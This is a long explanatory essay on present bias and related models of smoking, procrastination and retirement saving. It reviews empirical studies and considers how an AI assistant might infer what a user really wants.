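In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported this pattern in annual cigarette sales across US states from 1955 to 1985. In an earlier version of their paper, Gruber and Koszegi (2000) repeated the analysis with more years of data and found that the effect of future prices largely vanished once they allowed for a separate trend in each state. They also doubted that smokers could have known next year's price, because only 8 of the 160 increases in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 became law at least a year before they took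 effect.

Gruber and Kőszegi devised a better test, using the months after a tax increase passed but before it took effect. They measured smoking with US birth records from 1989 to 1996, which cover about 4 million births a year and show how much each mother smoked. Women smoked less before the price rose, by about 1.8% for a tax increase that would raise the price by 10%. The estimate is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

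In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. People stocked up, so sales rose from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December, then fell to about 6. An assistant that saw only orders would have wrongly concluded that the announcement made people want to smoke more.

Women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and some may have underreported their smoking. But a separate survey found almost the same smoking rate among pregnant women, and underreporting would matter only if it increased whenever a state passed a tax. The evidence is good enough to rule out the view that smokers don't think ahead.

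### Why the same evidence fits present bias

A smoker can think ahead and still fail to stick to a plan. Gruber and Kőszegi's only change to Becker and Murphy's theory was to multiply everything after the present by β. Their smoker, who is sophisticated, also cuts down when a future tax increase is announced, for the same reason as Becker and Murphy's smoker. Someone who is going to smoke less later has less to gain from keeping up the habit now.

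The two theories predict slightly different responses to increases one month and two months away. Gruber and Kőszegi could not measure the difference because their data were barely enough to detect any advance response. They say that they could not tell the theories apart and had not proved that smokers are present-biased.

They based their case for present bias on other evidence. The average American smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% expected to have stopped five years later, but only 31% had. For those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations were almost no use in predicting who would quit. Five years later, 74% of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue.

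Some smokers also punish themselves for smoking. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. Gruber and Kőszegi distinguish such self-control devices from quitting aids. A nicotine patch makes abstaining less unpleasant, so any smoker trying to stop might want one. Tearing up money only makes smoking more unpleasant, and a consistent planner would have no reason to do it.

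The choice between the theories matters for policy because the same response to a charge can help the woman under one theory and harm her under the other. Suppose each cigarette she smokes carries a charge of 3.3. If she is present-biased with c = 10, the value of smoking at the moment of choice falls from 2.2 to −1.1, and she smokes on 25% of occasions instead of 90%. If she is resource-rational, smoking now gives her −4.4 and abstaining still gives −3.3, so she also smokes on 25% of occasions. But whenever the charge makes her abstain, she gains 1.1 in long-run value if she is present-biased and loses 2.2 if she is resource-rational.

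If smokers are rational addicts, a government's only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm that smoking does to other people. Present bias would add a second reason, the harm smokers do to themselves, which economists call an internality. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated this harm from shortened lives alone. They valued a worker's life at $6.4 million, which implied that an extra year at the end of life was worth about $99,000. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and that loss, spread over a lifetime of smoking, came to $30.45 a pack.

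The calculation assumed a mild bias, with β = 0.9 over a month. A smoker with this bias ignores a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is lower, because a sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less today to make later restraint easier. The calculation gave taxes between $0.33 and $2.89, depending on how quickly the stock fades and how strongly it drives smoking.

The lowest figure, $0.33, requires smokers to adjust very slowly to a price change, but in the data they adjusted quickly. The change in smoking between the seventh and thirteenth months after a tax increase was about an eighth of the change in the first six, while the $0.33 case implies about three quarters. Gruber and Kőszegi concluded that the tax should be at least a dollar a pack higher than under rational addiction. The average US tax at the time was 65 cents.

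One could object that this calculation judges the smoker's choices by long-run preferences rather than by preferences at the moment of lighting up. Gruber and Kőszegi partly answer this by arguing that a small permanent tax makes the smoker better off as judged at any moment, including that one. Today's self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today, since the last puff was barely worth it, and gains noticeably from smoking less in the future. This argument supports a tax of a few cents, but it doesn't establish that every one of the smoker's selves would agree to a dollar.

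There is also some direct evidence that taxes make smokers better off. Gruber, writing in the policy magazine Regulation (2002), describes a study with Sendhil Mullainathan which found that smokers in the United States and Canada reported greater well-being after cigarette taxes rose. If rational addiction were right, their well-being should have fallen. Gruber admits that this was not an ideal experiment. Something else may have improved in the places that raised their taxes, so the finding counts against rational addiction, but not decisively.

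### Measuring the bias

Researchers can't estimate β from a record of who smokes alone. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) compared what smokers did with how much they would pay for a future incentive to abstain. The experiment ran from March to June 2017 and followed 397 American smokers for 12 weeks. Levy and White (2017) registered it as *Estimating Biased Beliefs in Cigarette Smoking Cessation*.

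Each week the participants reported whether they had smoked in the past seven days. Some then had to photograph themselves taking a saliva test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. To encourage honesty, the researchers held a weekly lottery with a $50 prize for someone whose report matched their test, whether or not they had smoked. A second lottery paid $100 to someone who reported abstaining and passed the test. The checks seem to have worked, since 98% of participants admitted to smoking in at least one week.

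At three points, participants made choices about later weeks, typically between $100 if they did not smoke in week 10 and $40 whether or not they smoked. By varying the unconditional amount, the researchers measured how much each person valued the conditional payment. During the second month, they also paid a randomly chosen two thirds of the participants for each week of abstinence, usually $20 and sometimes $100.

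Participants were far too optimistic about abstaining. If valuing a $100 reward for abstaining at $50 means expecting a 50% chance of abstaining, the average prediction was nearly 40 percentage points too high. When asked directly at the start, participants put their chance of abstaining in a given week at 50% to 60%, but no more than 20% of them abstained in any week.

This simple reading of the valuations is slightly wrong, and Chaloupka and colleagues used the difference to estimate how much present bias people expect in themselves. A conditional payment is worth the cash a person expects to receive, plus or minus the value to them of being pushed to abstain. Someone who expects to choose well in week 10 sees the push as a nuisance, since it may make them abstain when they would rather smoke, while someone who expects to give in too easily may welcome it and value the payment more.

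Their statistical model is the Boltzmann model with present bias added, so we can report its results in our example's notation. For a week of smoking, the estimated immediate benefit b, the discomfort that smoking avoids, was 8.88, and the delayed cost c was 8.78. The average β was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.73), but the average participant believed it was 0.85. Participants therefore knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. According to the model, they expected to abstain in 20% of weeks without payment but did so in 5%.

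A β of 0.67 implies a much stronger bias than the 0.9 that Gruber and Kőszegi assumed. With middling values for the addictive stock, using 0.67 in their formula raises the best tax from $1.70 a pack to about $6.30. In *Regulation*, Gruber gives a range of $5 to $10 for smokers with a severe bias.

Chaloupka and colleagues' abstract says that smokers lose about $400 a week "under their own long-run preferences". That isn't quite what their estimates show.

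| Preferences used to judge a week of smoking | Value | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Addicted smoker, present bias included | 3.00 | +$2,726 |
| Addicted smoker, present bias removed | 0.10 | +$91 |
| Smoker after addiction has eased, present bias removed | −0.455 | −$414 |

Removing present bias takes away nearly all of the apparent benefit but leaves smoking roughly neutral. An addicted smoker who gave the future its full weight would still smoke in about half of weeks. The loss of $414 appears only when we also count how much easier abstaining becomes after a month of being paid to try. In the third month, participants who had been paid abstained about 6 percentage points more often than the others, which the researchers translated into a gain of 0.555 in the value of abstaining.

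The dollar amounts also assume that each dollar is equally valuable, even in the thousands, although nobody in the experiment faced a choice involving more than a few hundred dollars. The researchers converted value into money by measuring how strongly people responded to payments of up to $400, and the response was weak. For someone otherwise undecided, a $400 payment would raise the chance of abstaining from 50% to only 61%. Dividing by such a small response produces very large sums, including an immediate cost of about $8,100 for abstaining for one week.

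The uncertainty is also large. The confidence interval for the value of a dollar includes zero, and the $414 loss has a p-value of 0.34, so the data are compatible with no loss. The researchers think $414 is probably too low, because a month of attempts doesn't end an addiction. They may be right, but the experiment gives much better evidence that smokers are present-biased than that smoking makes them worse off by any particular amount.

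Given these estimates, an assistant should not treat present bias alone as proof that the woman in our example is making a mistake. Much depends on whether she would find life without cigarettes easier than she expects. The participants seem to have judged this poorly. Before the paid month, they expected it to make later abstinence easier by only 0.126, compared with an estimated 0.555, though the gap was not statistically significant. Afterwards they believed, on average, that it had made abstinence slightly harder, perhaps because the cravings were still fresh in their minds. This error was statistically significant.

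### Smokers who put their own money at risk

Someone who volunteers to pay a penalty for smoking probably doesn't simply want to smoke. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a commitment device with such a penalty. Smokers who signed up opened a savings account that paid no interest and added to it for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's money to charity.

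Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) accepted. They put in an average of 553 pesos, or about $11, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. People who said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke were more likely to accept, as we would expect of sophisticated smokers, but this difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other characteristics.

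The offer helped. A year later, the bank tested people from the whole study at short notice, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers in the control group, of whom between 9% and 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who did not take the test. In the largest wave of the study, the bank reached only 64% of participants, but similar proportions of each group.

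At six months, 54 of the 83 people who signed had failed and lost their deposits. Of the 29 who passed, 14 also passed at twelve months, along with 7 who had failed earlier. Giné and colleagues point out that the people who failed had usually stopped making deposits early, so they lost less. Some of them may also have smoked less than they otherwise would have, but others probably kept the same habit and had less money.

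For the 83 people who signed, the Boltzmann reading of their earlier smoking is hard to defend, because they paid to make smoking less attractive. A bank employee also visited most of them every week to collect deposits, which added some social pressure. The 698 people who declined are harder to interpret. Some may have been content to smoke. Others may have naively thought they could stop without help, or realistically expected to lose the money. An assistant should not treat a user's refusal of a spending cap as proof that the user wants to smoke.

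Signing also doesn't show that present bias is the cause. A resource-rational smoker might sign because a clear rule and a weekly visitor reduce the effort of resisting. In either case, the smoker has asked for help with a particular limit, and an assistant can enforce it without settling which model is correct.

### Whether to trust a smoker's reflection

Most smokers express regret when researchers ask about their habit. In Chaloupka and colleagues' experiment, 86% regretted having started. They also cite a 2004 survey by Fong and colleagues, whose title describes regret among smokers in four countries as "near-universal".

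Regret about starting is limited evidence that continuing to smoke is a mistake. A resource-rational smoker who incurs a penalty of 3.3 for resisting each cigarette has good reason to wish they had never started, since starting created that penalty. But they may still be right that stopping now would be too hard. To apply the reflective-endorsement model, an assistant needs to know what the smoker thinks about continuing. In the experiment, 86% of smokers regretted starting, but only a third planned to quit within six months.

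People may also overstate how likely they are to quit. When Chaloupka and colleagues asked participants directly how likely they were to abstain without payment, the average answer was about 40%, but their choices about money implied 20%. The researchers suspect that people gave answers they thought would look good. A user who tells an assistant they are going to quit may be doing the same.

Reflection can also make smokers think too well of smoking. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) model a person who underestimates their own present bias and won't revise that view. When this person smokes more than they expected to, they remember what they did but not exactly why, so they explain it by changing some other belief. They may decide that smoking helps them concentrate or socialize, or that it harms them less than it harms other people.

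Our example shows how this could happen. Suppose b is 8.9, c is 10 and β is 0.67, but the woman believes β is 0.85, like the average participant in the experiment. She expects to value a cigarette at 8.9 − 8.5 = 0.4 when the time comes, which would mean smoking on about 60% of occasions, but she smokes on 90%. If she won't accept that she is more impatient than she thought, she can explain the difference by raising her estimate of b to 10.7, perhaps concluding that cigarettes help her work. Or she can keep b the same and lower her estimate of c to 7.9.

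If she reflects calmly on whether smoking is worth it, she puts the long-run value of a cigarette at 0.7 with the first belief and 1.0 with the second. Either way, she sincerely endorses a habit whose long-run value is −1.1. The belief also makes the habit worse. If she acts as though b were 10.7 but still counts only 0.67 of the cost, she will smoke on about 98% of occasions.

In Heidhues and colleagues' model, such beliefs can settle where they explain the person's behavior perfectly. The person then predicts their own smoking well and sees no reason to change their mind. This makes it less reliable to test self-knowledge by asking people what they will do and checking whether they are right. A smoker may correctly predict that they will keep smoking during a stressful period at work but be wrong that they will stop when it ends.

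Better information might not help the person much either. In the model, a smoker who learns of a new health risk cuts down, but by less than they expected. They conclude from this that they enjoy smoking even more than they thought, which can cancel some or all of the effect of the news.

The model shows that false beliefs of this kind are a coherent possibility, but not how many smokers hold them. Heidhues and colleagues support it mainly by showing that it fits patterns other researchers have found. For example, experienced payday-loan borrowers predict their usual borrowing well but mispredict how they would respond to new incentives. Heidhues and colleagues also predict that people who believe one excuse should tend to believe unrelated ones too, which someone could test on smokers. People who exaggerate how much smoking helps them socialize should also tend to exaggerate how harmful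 the alternatives are.

To apply the reflective-endorsement model to this woman, an assistant has to work out what she would think without the false belief. It can look up much of what it needs to know about c, since the risks of smoking are a medical matter. But b is the woman's own experience, and she is the main source of evidence about it. If the assistant dismisses what she says about b whenever she endorses smoking, it is replacing her reflection with its own view of what she should want.

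A better approach is to examine the reasons she gives. If she says smoking helps her concentrate, she could compare her work now with her work some months after stopping. Comparing on the first day without cigarettes would be unfair, because withdrawal may make it hard to concentrate. If she says she will quit when a project ends, the assistant can note the date and remind her of what she said. The 75-year-old who simply enjoys smoking with her friends makes no forecast and claims no hidden benefit, so less of her account could turn out to be false. Her endorsement deserves more trust, as does a wish to quit from someone who has committed money to quitting.

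| Model | What she is taken to want | What counts as the error | Whether to act against the choice | What evidence would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | To smoke, by a margin of 2.2 | The random slips, which include the 10% of occasions when she abstains | No | Much less frequent smoking, or evidence that her errors mostly point the same way |
| Present-biased (β = 0.67) | Whatever has the higher long-run value, which is abstaining if c is above 6.7 | Smoking because the benefit comes now, when c is above 6.7 | There is a case for it at c = 10, where each cigarette loses 1.1, but none if c is below 6.7 | A better estimate of c or β, or of how much easier abstaining becomes after she stops |
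| Resource-rational | Not to smoke, but only if resisting costs less than 1.1 | None while resisting costs 3.3; failing to quit, if the effort would soon fade and she could keep it up until then | No, unless doing so would spare her the effort of resisting | A separate measure of the effort and of how long it lasts |
| Reflective-endorsement | To stop, if she disowns the habit; to continue, if she endorses it | Every cigarette for the first woman, and none for the second | There is a case for it only with the first woman, and only if she would also accept the interference | Signs that her view rests on a false belief, or that she changes it when she learns more |

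## A task put off until the deadline

Smoking brings pleasure now and harm later, whereas a chore takes effort first, so a person who gives extra weight to the present tends to put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) work through an example about films in *Doing It Now or Later*.

### One report and four films

A man goes to the cinema every Saturday. Over the next four weeks it is showing a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and one starring Johnny Depp. He values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. He also has to write a report for work on one of these Saturdays, and will miss that week's film. The report brings the same later benefit whenever he writes it, so the only difference between the Saturdays is which film he misses.

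If the man is time-consistent, he misses the mediocre film and writes in week 1. If instead β = 1/2, he gives a film next week half the weight of a film tonight. If he is naive, he expects to write next week whenever he waits, whereas if he is sophisticated, he works out what he will really do.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, if naive | Naive man | Cost of waiting, if sophisticated | Sophisticated man |
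|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (half of 5) | Waits | 2.5 (half of 5) | Waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (half of 8) | Waits | 6.5 (half of 13) | Writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13) | Waits | 6.5 (half of 13) | Would wait |
| 4 | 13 | No later week | Writes | No later week | Would write |

The sophisticated man knows in week 2 that if he waits, he will wait again in week 3 and miss the Depp film, so he writes at once. He can safely wait in week 1 because he knows he will write in week 2. The time-consistent man sees films worth 26 in total, the sophisticated man 24 and the naive man only 16.

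These numbers lead to delay only if the bias is strong. With the β of 0.67 that researchers estimated for American smokers, even the naive man would write in week 1, because next week's film would be worth 3.35 to him. But O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a small bias can also do a naive person great harm. Suppose a task takes 10% more effort each day it is put off, and β is 0.9. Doing it tomorrow always seems to take 0.99 times the effort of doing it today, so the person waits every day, and after two weeks the task takes nearly four times as much effort. A sophisticated person with the same bias would never let the effort grow by more than about 11%.

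With smoking, we had to choose between what the person prefers when he lights up and what he prefers when he looks ahead. For most of the film example, we don't have to make that choice. In week 1, even with his bias, the naive man would rather write at once, for a loss of 3, than in week 4, for a loss of 6.5. He waits only because he wrongly expects to write in week 2, so correcting his forecast would be enough to get him to write in week 1 or week 2. By week 3 his forecast is accurate and he still prefers to wait, so telling him more about his habits won't help.

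### What a late report shows

An observer who knows only that the man wrote his report in week 4 has much less evidence. Suppose the observer treats the four Saturdays as four options and applies the Boltzmann model with α = 1. If the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, the chance that the man would give up the last one is about 1 in 25,000. The observer might conclude that those values are wrong and the man cared least about the Depp film, or that his choices are very noisy. The chance rises to 13% at α = 0.1 and to 25% at α = 0, where he picks a Saturday at random. Both conclusions are wrong for the naive man, who likes the Depp film best and makes none of his choices at random.

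A resource-rational observer would ask what the man stood to gain by waiting. Perhaps his manager often drops reports. If the manager has a 40% chance of dropping this one each week, the chance that the man still has to write it in week 4 is 0.6³, or 0.216. His expected loss from leaving it until then is 0.216 × 13, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 he would lose by writing it in week 1. Waiting is also slightly better in weeks 2 and 3, so a perfectly patient man would do what the naive man does. We can check this defense by looking at how often the manager dropped earlier reports. If the weekly chance is below about 39%, the man should have written the report in week 1.

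Difficulty imagining the future can also look like present bias. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models perfectly patient people who can only roughly imagine future events. Their estimate of an event falls between their noisy impression of it and what they would have expected beforehand. Suppose the man starts by assuming that he loses nothing by missing a Saturday film, and he gives this assumption and his impression of a later film equal weight. On average he will estimate the loss from missing next week's film at 2.5, and he will put off the report just as the naive man does. A trailer might change his plans by giving him a clearer impression of the later films. It would do less for a man who already imagines them clearly but discounts them.

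Under the reflective-endorsement model, the date matters less than whether the man stands by the delay. It is more useful to ask whether he would handle the next report the same way, and why, than whether he regrets missing the film. If he was right about the 40% chance, he made a good bet and lost, and he could regret that without having made a mistake. If he says he writes better under pressure, he can compare his late reports with his early ones.

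Students seem to put work off for a similar variety of reasons. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, analyzed records from 173 psychology students who had to take part in at least seven hours of experiments during a 16-week semester. Some finished early, some worked steadily and some did nearly everything near the deadline. One simulated student planned a late rush from the start, because the reward came only at the end of the semester while free time was enjoyable at once. Another discounted effort more steeply than rewards and kept changing the plan, first intending to start in two weeks and then, two weeks later, in another two. Some real students said they had waited for studies that interested them. Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulations with the records only qualitatively, so they showed that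 each explanation is plausible but not how many students it fits.

### Why completion dates cannot settle it

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that completion dates can't reveal present bias, even with plenty of data and under assumptions that favor the observer. A rush before the deadline is therefore not enough to identify it, though some researchers have classified people who chose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

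In this model, a person can do a task once, on any day up to a deadline, and may face a penalty for never doing it. Each day's net benefit from doing the task is drawn independently from the same distribution. The person knows the distribution and today's draw but not later ones, and discounts the future using β and δ. The observer can't see the costs or benefits but knows each day's exact completion rate, which is the probability that the person does the task that day if it is still undone. The film example doesn't fit this model because the man knows all four costs in advance and they rise every week.

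Heidhues and Strack show that the completion rate never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β and δ. Conversely, they prove that for any sequence of rates that never falls, and any β and δ, some distribution of costs and benefits would lead a person with those time preferences to produce exactly those rates. They prove this for people who are sophisticated or fully naive, but not for the partly naive. An observer therefore can't tell from the rates how present-biased someone is, or even rule out that the person is time-consistent.

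Even a patient person may wait for a more convenient day. As the deadline approaches, fewer days remain, so the person settles for less convenient ones and the completion rate rises. Present bias, measured by β, is another reason to wait, but an observer who can't see the costs can always explain the same behavior with a different β by assuming different costs.

In a three-day example, two people must each finish a task by day 3, and each day is equally likely to be easy, average or awful. For the patient person, the task has a disutility of 0 on an easy day, 4 on an average day and 12 on an awful day. The biased person, who has β = 1/2, differs only on awful days, when the disutility is 32.

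| | Patient person | Biased person |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost of waiting on day 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Perceived cost of waiting on day 2 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Does the task on day 1 if it costs | 0 | 0 |
| Does the task on day 2 if it costs | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 |
| Completion rates on days 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 |

On day 2, for instance, waiting means accepting whatever day 3 brings. That costs the patient person 5.3 on average and the biased person 12, which the biased person discounts to 6 because of β. Both would rather do the task on an average day 2, at a cost of 4. The completion rates are the same whether the biased person is naive or sophisticated. An observer who knew that an awful day costs only 12 could rule out β = 1/2, because someone with that bias would wait on an average day 2, and the completion rate would be 1/3 instead of 2/3.

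Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example, a parking fine due within 30 days. With suitable costs, the completion rates of a time-consistent person and a sophisticated one with β = 0.8 differ by less than 0.5% on any day. Both rates are just over 73% on the last day.

Researchers usually deal with hidden costs by assuming that their distribution has a standard shape, but the choice of shape can determine the answer. In another of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person is time-consistent, and the observer knows the average and spread of the payoffs but assumes the wrong shape. The observer then estimates β at between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the shape assumed, and so could find a substantial present bias in someone who has none. The logistic shape, which the Boltzmann model's noise implies for a choice between two options, gives about 0.76.

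### Data that would help

The observer could learn more about β by finding out each day how much the person would pay to keep the task open or to be rid of it. For a tax return, Heidhues and Strack suggest asking what the person would pay for immediate, hassle-free filing by someone else. The value of waiting should fall quickly as the days run out if the person is waiting for a better day, and more slowly if they are waiting because of present bias.

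Even these data only narrow the range of possible values. In the example with the time-consistent person, an observer who already knew that δ was 1 couldn't rule out any β from 0.82 to 1.28 after five periods of such data. After twenty periods, that observer could determine β quite precisely, but an observer who didn't know δ still couldn't rule out a β of 0.84.

Adding more deadlines seems to help much less in identifying present bias. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, simulated a task with three deadlines, 20 days apart, and a further penalty for each one missed. Completion rates rose before each deadline and dropped after it, with or without present bias. Once they adjusted the hidden costs, someone with β = 0.8 behaved almost exactly like someone with β = 1. Forgetting the task can produce patterns that their model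 can't otherwise explain, though they doubt that real data would show them clearly. An assistant has an advantage here, because a user who asks to postpone a task has remembered it.

Another approach is to change which dates are available. If the naive man could write only in week 1 or week 4, he would choose week 1, because 3 is less than 6.5. When he can also write in weeks 2 and 3, he ends up writing in week 4. A time-consistent person would never make this reversal, and Freeman developed a test for naivety based on it.

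The test can also identify sophisticated people, who may do a task too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone with β = 1/2 has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The benefits are 12, 18 and 18, and the costs, in missed sports broadcasts, are 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is best in the long run. But a sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. If they couldn't write it on Sunday, they would wait until Saturday.

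### People who want to get it over with

In *Task completion without commitment*, Freeman and Laughren (2024) used this test in an online experiment with 82 participants. The task was a set of chores, each a line of Greek letters to transcribe. From Monday to Thursday, participants chose "today" or "not today" for the chores under many different schedules, one of which the researchers had randomly selected to count. Participants who met all the requirements earned 25 Canadian dollars.

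The researchers had hoped to identify naive and sophisticated people, but most participants wanted to finish. When there were two possible dates, participants chose the earlier one 78% of the time. Even when waiting would have meant fewer chores, they chose the earlier date 52% of the time. For example, 46% preferred 25 chores today to 20 tomorrow, which meant about six extra minutes of work. Freeman and Laughren fitted the present-biased model to these choices and estimated β at 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.96), a bias toward the future. Only 1% of the sets of related choices contained the reversal that reveals naivety, and 8% the one that reveals sophistication.

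Freeman and Laughren think the most likely reason participants finished early is an urge to get tasks started. Participants were not guarding against later temptation, as the sophisticated person does on Friday, because there were only two dates and anyone who waited had to do the work on the second. Earlier experiments with similar chores found that people preferred to delay them, but some of those experiments let participants divide the work between dates, so a person could satisfy the urge by doing a few chores now and leaving the rest.

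An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that users are inclined to put off every small job. The experiment is weaker evidence about large tasks such as the man's report, because the chores took about half an hour, and participants received daily reminders and had to log in every day anyway.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

Wanting an early deadline, like wanting any other commitment device, looks like good evidence of present bias, but not wanting one is little evidence against it. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even people who know they are present-biased never want an earlier deadline, because each extra day is another chance that the task will be easy to do. They might want one if hard days tended to follow one another.

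Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. One group of 81 students had a week to complete one list for $20, and another group of 197 had two weeks to complete up to three lists for $15 each. In each group, some randomly chosen students could set themselves earlier deadlines. Students who missed a deadline they had set earned nothing for that list.

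Many students wanted deadlines. When they had one list, 31% set a deadline, and when they had three, 33% to 62% set one for the first list, depending on the session. But being able to set deadlines did not reliably help them.

| | Could set own deadlines | Researchers set deadlines | Only the final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list completed | 57% | Not tested | 46% |
| Share of three lists completed | 37% | 41% | 47% |

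The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The gap in the second row, between 37% and 47%, is statistically significant, so the option to set deadlines seems to have done some harm.

Overconfidence may explain this. Students with three lists estimated an 83% to 90% chance of completing them all, but no more than 38% did so under any deadline arrangement. Mistakes were common and hard to find, and an early deadline left less time to correct them. Fewer than half of the students who started within a few hours of a deadline completed the list, compared with at least 70% of those who started a week or more ahead. Some of this gap may exist because more diligent students start earlier. Failure also discouraged students, and 92% of those who gave up on the first list never attempted the second.

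Bisin and Hyndman classified 42% of the students as present-biased. These students finished later than the others when they had one list, but not when they had three. The classification is somewhat circular, because students count as biased if their survey answers resemble those of students who set deadlines.

There is better evidence that people want deadlines than that deadlines help them. A well-known earlier study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found that deadlines improved students' performance. Bisin and Hyndman reanalyzed its first experiment and found that students who set their own deadlines had higher final grades, but that the improvement on the tasks with deadlines was not statistically significant.

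### The fifth postponement

Suppose a user has a report due in a week and asks their assistant, for the fifth day in a row, to move the work to tomorrow. The user could be patiently waiting for a suitable day. If a third of days are suitable, the chance of five unsuitable days in a row is about 13%.

Suppose the user also told the assistant each time that they were 80% sure they would write the report the next day. If those forecasts were accurate and the days independent, the first four plans would all fail only once in 625 times. The user is almost certainly too optimistic. The cause could be naivety about present bias or, as with Bisin and Hyndman's students, overconfidence about the work. In either case, the assistant can move the report and point out that the last four plans failed. It should do this while plenty of time remains, since accurate forecasts helped the naive man in weeks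 1 and 2 but not in week 3.

The assistant could also offer to draft the report immediately, which resembles Heidhues and Strack's question about the tax return. A user who accepts probably wanted the report done and was avoiding the effort. A user who declines because the sales figures arrive on Thursday has a good reason to wait. If the user wants to write the report themselves, the assistant could suggest writing one paragraph today. That would make use of any urge to get tasks started and leave more time to fix problems.

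Refusing to move the report would achieve little, because the user can ignore the calendar. Sending an unfinished draft to the manager would be a much more serious override, and a bad mistake if the user was waiting for the figures.

A user who wants more pressure could ask for it in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, find that when an employer can't observe how burdensome a task is for a worker who procrastinates, the best incentives typically punish delay more as time passes. An assistant could adapt this by rescheduling a task freely at first, asking for a reason the third time and for a definite plan the fifth. But the result concerns an employer who loses money from the delay, so the assistant would need the user's agreement. Given Bisin and Hyndman's results, a start date may help the user more than a strict early deadline for finishing.

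For the man who wrote his report in week 4, the four models give these verdicts:

| Model | What he is taken to want | What counts as the error | Whether to act against the choice | What evidence would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | To miss the last film rather than any other, unless he is very noisy | None if he cared least about the last film; otherwise a random slip | No | Separate evidence of how much he values each film |
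| Present-biased (β = 1/2) | To write in week 1 and miss the film worth 3 | Waiting in weeks 1, 2 and 3, which costs him 10 in total | Not in weeks 1 and 2, when correcting his forecast is enough; there is a case for it in week 3, when writing would save him 5 | His choice when only weeks 1 and 4 are available, or what he would pay each week to be rid of the report |
| Resource-rational | To avoid writing a report that his manager may drop | None if the weekly chance of that is above about 39%; waiting, if it is lower and he could have known | No, though a clearer idea of the later films may help him plan | How often his manager drops reports, or a change of plan after he sees a trailer |
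| Reflective-endorsement | To delay, if he stands by it; to write earlier, if he disowns the delay | The delay, if he would disown it given what he could have known at the time | There is a case for it only if he disowns the delay and would accept the interference | Whether he would handle the next report the same way, and whether his reasons are true |

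## A worker who saves too little for retirement

Unlike the man who put off his report, who learned the consequences within a month, a worker who saves too little for retirement may not learn them for thirty years and can't try again.

### A life in two stages

Consider a nurse whose life has two stages of equal length, work and retirement. She earns money only in the first stage, her savings earn no interest, and she has no other pension. She saves a share s of her income, so she spends 1 − s while working and s in retirement. Suppose the value of spending is its logarithm, which means that an extra dollar matters more to her when she has less. She chooses s to maximize:

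ln(1 − s) + βδ × ln(s)

At the best s, moving a dollar from one stage to the other gains her nothing. This happens when 1/(1 − s) = βδ/s, which gives:

s = βδ/(1 + βδ)

If she saves 30%, then βδ is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An observer who assumes she has no present bias concludes that δ is 0.43 and that she wants to save 30%. An observer who assumes she has the smokers' β of 0.67 concludes that δ is 0.64. On that estimate, her long-run target, with β set to 1, is 0.64/1.64, or 39%, so she is saving 9 percentage points too little.

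Her saving reveals only the product βδ, so it can't show which observer is right. Both values of δ are plausible. If each stage lasts 30 years, a δ of 0.43 means she discounts the future by about 2.8% a year, and a δ of 0.64 means about 1.5%. The target also depends on the assumed bias. It would be 32% with β = 0.9 and 46% with β = 0.5. Researchers measured the β of 0.67 over a few weeks of smoking, and it may not describe saving over a career. The example also treats her whole working life as the present, whereas a present-biased person would more realistically save slightly too little every month.

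The 9-point gap between the two savings rates makes only a small difference to the nurse. If the second observer is right, saving 30% instead of 39% is about as bad for her as losing 1.8% of her income. If the first observer is right, being made to save 39% is about equally bad. Saving 34.5% would be equivalent to losing less than 0.5% of her income in either case. Hedging works well here because there are only two candidate models and the nurse can choose a rate in between. It helped little with the smoker, whose planner could be anything.

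### Staying at the default

Many workers never choose a contribution rate. Suppose an employer enrolls a warehouse worker in a 401(k), the usual US workplace retirement account, at a default of 3% of his pay, and he leaves it there. Changing the rate would take effort that he would pay $200 to avoid. Being d percentage points away from his ideal rate costs him $50 × d² over his time at the company. Changing is worthwhile only if 50d² is more than 200, which means d is more than 2. If he is resource-rational, his staying at 3% shows only that his ideal rate is between 1% and 5%.

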